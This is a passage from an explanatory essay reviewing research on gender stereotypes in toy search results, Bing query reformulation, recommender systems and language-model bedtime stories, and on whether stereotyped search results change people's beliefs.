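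An engine that only matched words would produce this overlap. Even titles picked at random from those containing "girls" would be full of princesses and unicorns, because sellers put those words in the same titles. Sellers' text could also explain some of the neutral results. A title such as "dollhouse for girls, kids and toddlers" matches the girls' search and the neutral search but not the boys' search, so the neutral results would lean toward girls even if the engine only matched words.

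This doesn't rule out the ranking system as a source of the stereotypes. Thousands of titles may match a search, and the ranking determines which few dozen a shopper sees. A search engine that learns from clicks and purchases could rank the most stereotyped titles higher or lower. Pessach and Poblete did not study ranking. To find out, someone would have to compare the share of girls-only titles among all the products that match "dollhouse for kids" with their share on the first page. Amazon has the data for this comparison, but the catalog sample is not public.

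Sellers' words can also shape how a system represents products. Many language systems store each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that words used in similar contexts are close together. When Pessach and Poblete trained embeddings on descriptions of children's toys, "girl" was close to "queen" and "unicorn", and "boy" to "monster truck" and "dinosaur". A search engine built on such embeddings could apply these associations to a search that mentions no gender. Training only on the inclusive products roughly halved a standard measure of bias, from 1.17 to 0.60, where 0 means no bias. Pessach and Poblete did not test either version in a working search engine, so it is unclear whether shoppers would notice a difference.

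Stereotypes could also come from user ratings. *A Closer Look on Gender Stereotypes in Movie Recommender Systems* (2025) examined MovieLens 1M, a widely used collection of film ratings, and found that the ratings of 74.5% of its 6,040 users fit gender stereotypes. A recommender trained on those ratings could learn the pattern without using any descriptions.

There is also some evidence that search results reflect gender inequality in society. Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022), in *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, searched Google Images for "person" in the main language of each country, first for 37 countries and later for 52. More men tended to appear in the results for countries with greater gender inequality. This correlation across countries can't show whether the imbalance comes from the available pictures, users' clicks or the ranking.

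### What searchers ask for

Searchers may add gender to their searches themselves. Raj, Craswell and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Patterns of gender-specializing query reformulation*, using logs from Microsoft's search engine Bing, where Raj was an intern. They extracted about 4.7 million pairs of consecutive searches from 2021 in which the second search repeated the first and added a gender, such as "leadership quotes" followed by "leadership quotes by women". People really made these searches, unlike the queries in the toy study, but the logs do not record why.

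People added a gender 15.7 times as often in shopping and fashion as across all topics. Only 13% of the additions came from clicking a recommended query at the top of the results page, both overall and within shopping and fashion, so recommendations cannot explain the higher rate there. In 64% of cases people edited the query in the search box, although autocomplete, which the toy study measured, may have finished the phrase for some of them.

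Recommendations may still play a part. In topics where people added a gender to their searches more often, a larger share of those additions tended to come from recommended queries. Raj and colleagues suggest that the two may drive each other to some extent. A search engine that learns from past searches would recommend "for men" because people have typed it, and each click on the recommendation would strengthen the link between the topic and that gender.

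The second search seemed to work better. People clicked on its results 2.6 times as often as on the first set, and in 62% of the cases with a click, the chosen result had not appeared on the first page. The increase probably overstates the effect of the gender term, because the sample includes only people who had not settled for their first results, and almost any second search would look better by comparison. Comparing them with people who added something else, such as "for hiking" after "durable shoes", would show how much of the improvement came from the gender term.

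Adding a gender to a search can correct a skew in the results or reinforce it. Results for shoes at Dillard's, a department store, showed mainly women's shoes, and some people then added "for men". But results for "cordless razor" already featured mostly men, and people added "for men" to that search as well. The researchers used embeddings to estimate which gender each original query leaned toward, then compared that with the gender people added. The correlations were weak for every topic, between −0.2 and 0.2. Across all topics, the additions tended slightly to correct the lean, but in shopping they tended slightly to reinforce it.

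The additions also changed which websites people were likely to see. The researchers estimated that the site of the magazine *Men's Health* became 2.3 times as visible as before, while that of the Mayo Clinic, a leading medical center, became only 0.8 times as visible. If toy searches work the same way, a manufacturer that puts "for girls" in a title becomes easier to find when someone types those words. That would give sellers a reason to write titles like those Pessach and Poblete found.

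It is unclear how far this applies to toys. The researchers looked for "women", "men", "female", "male" and their variants, which mostly describe adults. Someone buying shoes may need to specify a men's size, which isn't necessary for a puzzle, and clothing could account for much of the 15.7-fold rate. In a separate trial on one day of search logs, the researchers used an automated method that found "girls", "boys" and "kids" among the terms people add in this way, but they did not analyze those searches further.

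### Whether demand justifies the results

A retailer could say that it is only giving shoppers what they ask for. The Bing logs partly support this, since most people who added a gender to their search did so without clicking a recommendation, and they were then more likely to find something worth clicking. Kay, Matuszek and Munson also found, in *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (2015), that people rated image search results higher when the workers' genders matched the stereotype of the job. A store that ignored such preferences might lose customers.

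This defense is strongest when the shopper has named a gender, though even "toys for girls" specifies only who the toy is for, not that it should be pink. It is weaker for a neutral search. A parent who types "toy drones for kids" has not asked for a boys' selection, and one who has typed only "toy drones for" has not asked for the suggestion "for boys".

Most people who buy drones may well buy them for boys, so a retailer that assumes this could be making a reasonable guess, and a good guess saves the shopper time. But the guess also narrows what everyone else sees, and it relies on past purchases that the retailer's own earlier suggestions and results may have influenced.

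A retailer that wanted to be fair would need to decide what fair results look like. Raj and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with men's and women's sporting events. A search engine could show both equally, or in proportion to how often the events take place, how much online content there is about them (supply), or how often people search for them (demand). They don't pick one, and they warn that every option except the equal split may be skewed toward one gender.

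These options would produce very different results pages for a neutral toy search. Based on the catalog figures, matching supply would mean showing more than two girls-only products for every boys-only one. An equal split would show the same number of each, and matching demand would reproduce what parents already buy. It is unclear what matching the real world would mean, because children who don't play with dolls now might also enjoy them.

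All four options also assume that every result has a gender. Most products on Amazon don't name one, so a store could show mainly those for a neutral search and avoid having to choose a proportion for each gender. This approach seems to suit toys better than sporting events, though a toy whose title names no gender can still come in a pink box.

### Recommendations and AI-written stories

Ungruh, Al Nahadi and Pera (2025), in *Mirror, Mirror*, studied recommendations, which the toy study did not cover and which reach people who have not searched for anything. They tested a wide range of recommendation algorithms on MovieLens and on book data from Goodreads, and checked the top ten recommendations for stereotypes about gender, race and religion. Gender stereotypes were the most common and appeared in almost every list.

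That may be less bad than it sounds, because a list of ten items has ten chances to include a stereotype. If one film in four contained a gender stereotype, 94% of lists drawn at random would have at least one. The finding therefore reflects the available films and books as much as the algorithms. In line with this, Ungruh and colleagues found no algorithm that consistently recommended more stereotypical items than the others. *Exploring Children's Exposure to Stereotypes via Recommender Systems*, a related study from the same university, used similar data but found that certain content-based and deep-learning algorithms were more prone to recommending such items. Both studies measured what algorithms could recommend to children, not what children saw.

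Language models can produce stereotypes without a product catalog. In *Once Upon a Bias*, Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues (2026) studied bedtime stories from 16 models. Each request named a storyteller, such as a grandmother, and the family's country of origin. The researchers made each request once for a daughter and once for a son, repeated every request five times, and kept 62,873 stories.

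The stories for sons used 8.5% more words about agency (roughly, acting and achieving) and 6.7% fewer about communion (caring and belonging). All 15 models with enough usable stories leaned in this direction, although the evidence for one was weak. The difference is small, at less than half an agency word in a 150-word story. Three people also rated 50 pairs of stories. Their ratings agreed fairly well with the word counts for communion but only weakly for agency, so a reader might not notice that the sons' stories are any bolder.

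No seller's title or shopper's click came between the request and the story, so the models must have learned the association in training, though the study can't show at which stage. The study also didn't include a neutral request for a story for "my child", which would have shown whether a model assumes a gender when nobody gives one. Muthukumarana and colleagues note that they have not shown that the stories harm children, or that the models stereotype more than human authors do.

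### What stereotyped results do to people

Experiments on image search give the most direct evidence about whether stereotypes affect people, but their results conflict. Kay and colleagues asked American adults on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, what percentage of workers in various jobs were women. Two weeks later, they showed the same people image search results with an altered gender balance and immediately asked again. The images accounted for about 7% of the second answer, far less than people's original opinions did.

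Vlasceanu and Amodio found larger effects by choosing jobs that few people know, such as peruker (a wigmaker) and lapidary (a cutter of gems). They showed 130 American adults image results with either nine men to every woman or equal numbers. Participants judged a woman more likely than a man to have the job in 31% of cases after seeing mostly men, and in 58% after seeing equal numbers. The images also influenced whether they would hire a male or a female applicant.

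For *Online images amplify gender bias* (2024), Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues ran an experiment in which people used Google itself instead of prepared pages. A nationally representative sample of Americans, 423 of whom finished the task, looked up occupations in either Google Images or Google News. Afterwards, those who used Google Images associated the occupations more strongly with a gender than those who used Google News.

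In *Measuring Machine Learning Harms from Stereotypes*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) looked for wider effects and found none. They asked 600 adults to imagine searching the photo album on their phone for an object. Some saw a search for "oven" that wrongly returned three pictures of women, some saw the same error with men, and others saw a search for "bowl" that wrongly returned women. The groups did not differ significantly in their beliefs about women, their attitudes toward women, or how they labeled new pictures.

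These results can be reconciled. Most people already have a view about women and ovens, so one more page of search results does little to change it, whereas few have any view about perukers. The other three experiments also tested the same association that the search results had shown, while many of Wang and colleagues' questions were broader, such as how warm or competent women are. A brief exposure seems able to shift a specific belief, particularly a weak one, without changing how people think about gender in general. Wang and colleagues suggest that wider effects may build up too slowly for an experiment like theirs to detect.

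They did find that stereotyped errors bothered people. When they asked 100 adults to rate from 0 to 9 how harmful various errors felt to them personally, women rated errors that reinforced a stereotype about one point higher than neutral errors, while men showed no clear difference. In a second study, with 300 people, the gap was 0.67 points for women and 0.33 for men. Asking directly about harm may prompt people to look for it, so a shopper glancing at a page might feel less harm.

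Some errors that broke a stereotype also upset people. Men in particular disliked it when the system labeled a picture of a man with something like lipstick or a skirt. Wang and colleagues think this may reflect anxiety about masculinity or hostility toward transgender people, and they argue that designers should give such reactions less weight. A store that mixed princess costumes into its boys' results could expect similar complaints and would have to decide how much weight to give them.

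All four experiments tested adults, and none involved toys or query suggestions, so their results apply more to the parent who does the searching than to the child. Young children may be easier to influence because they have had less time to form opinions. But many already know which toys are supposedly for whom, and for those children another page of pink dolls might change as little as the ovens did. The magazine experiment by Spinner and colleagues tested children but did not involve a search engine.

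Search results could also affect children who never see them, by changing what their parents buy. None of these experiments measured purchases. A retailer could test for this effect by turning off gendered suggestions for a random half of its shoppers and comparing what the two halves bought.
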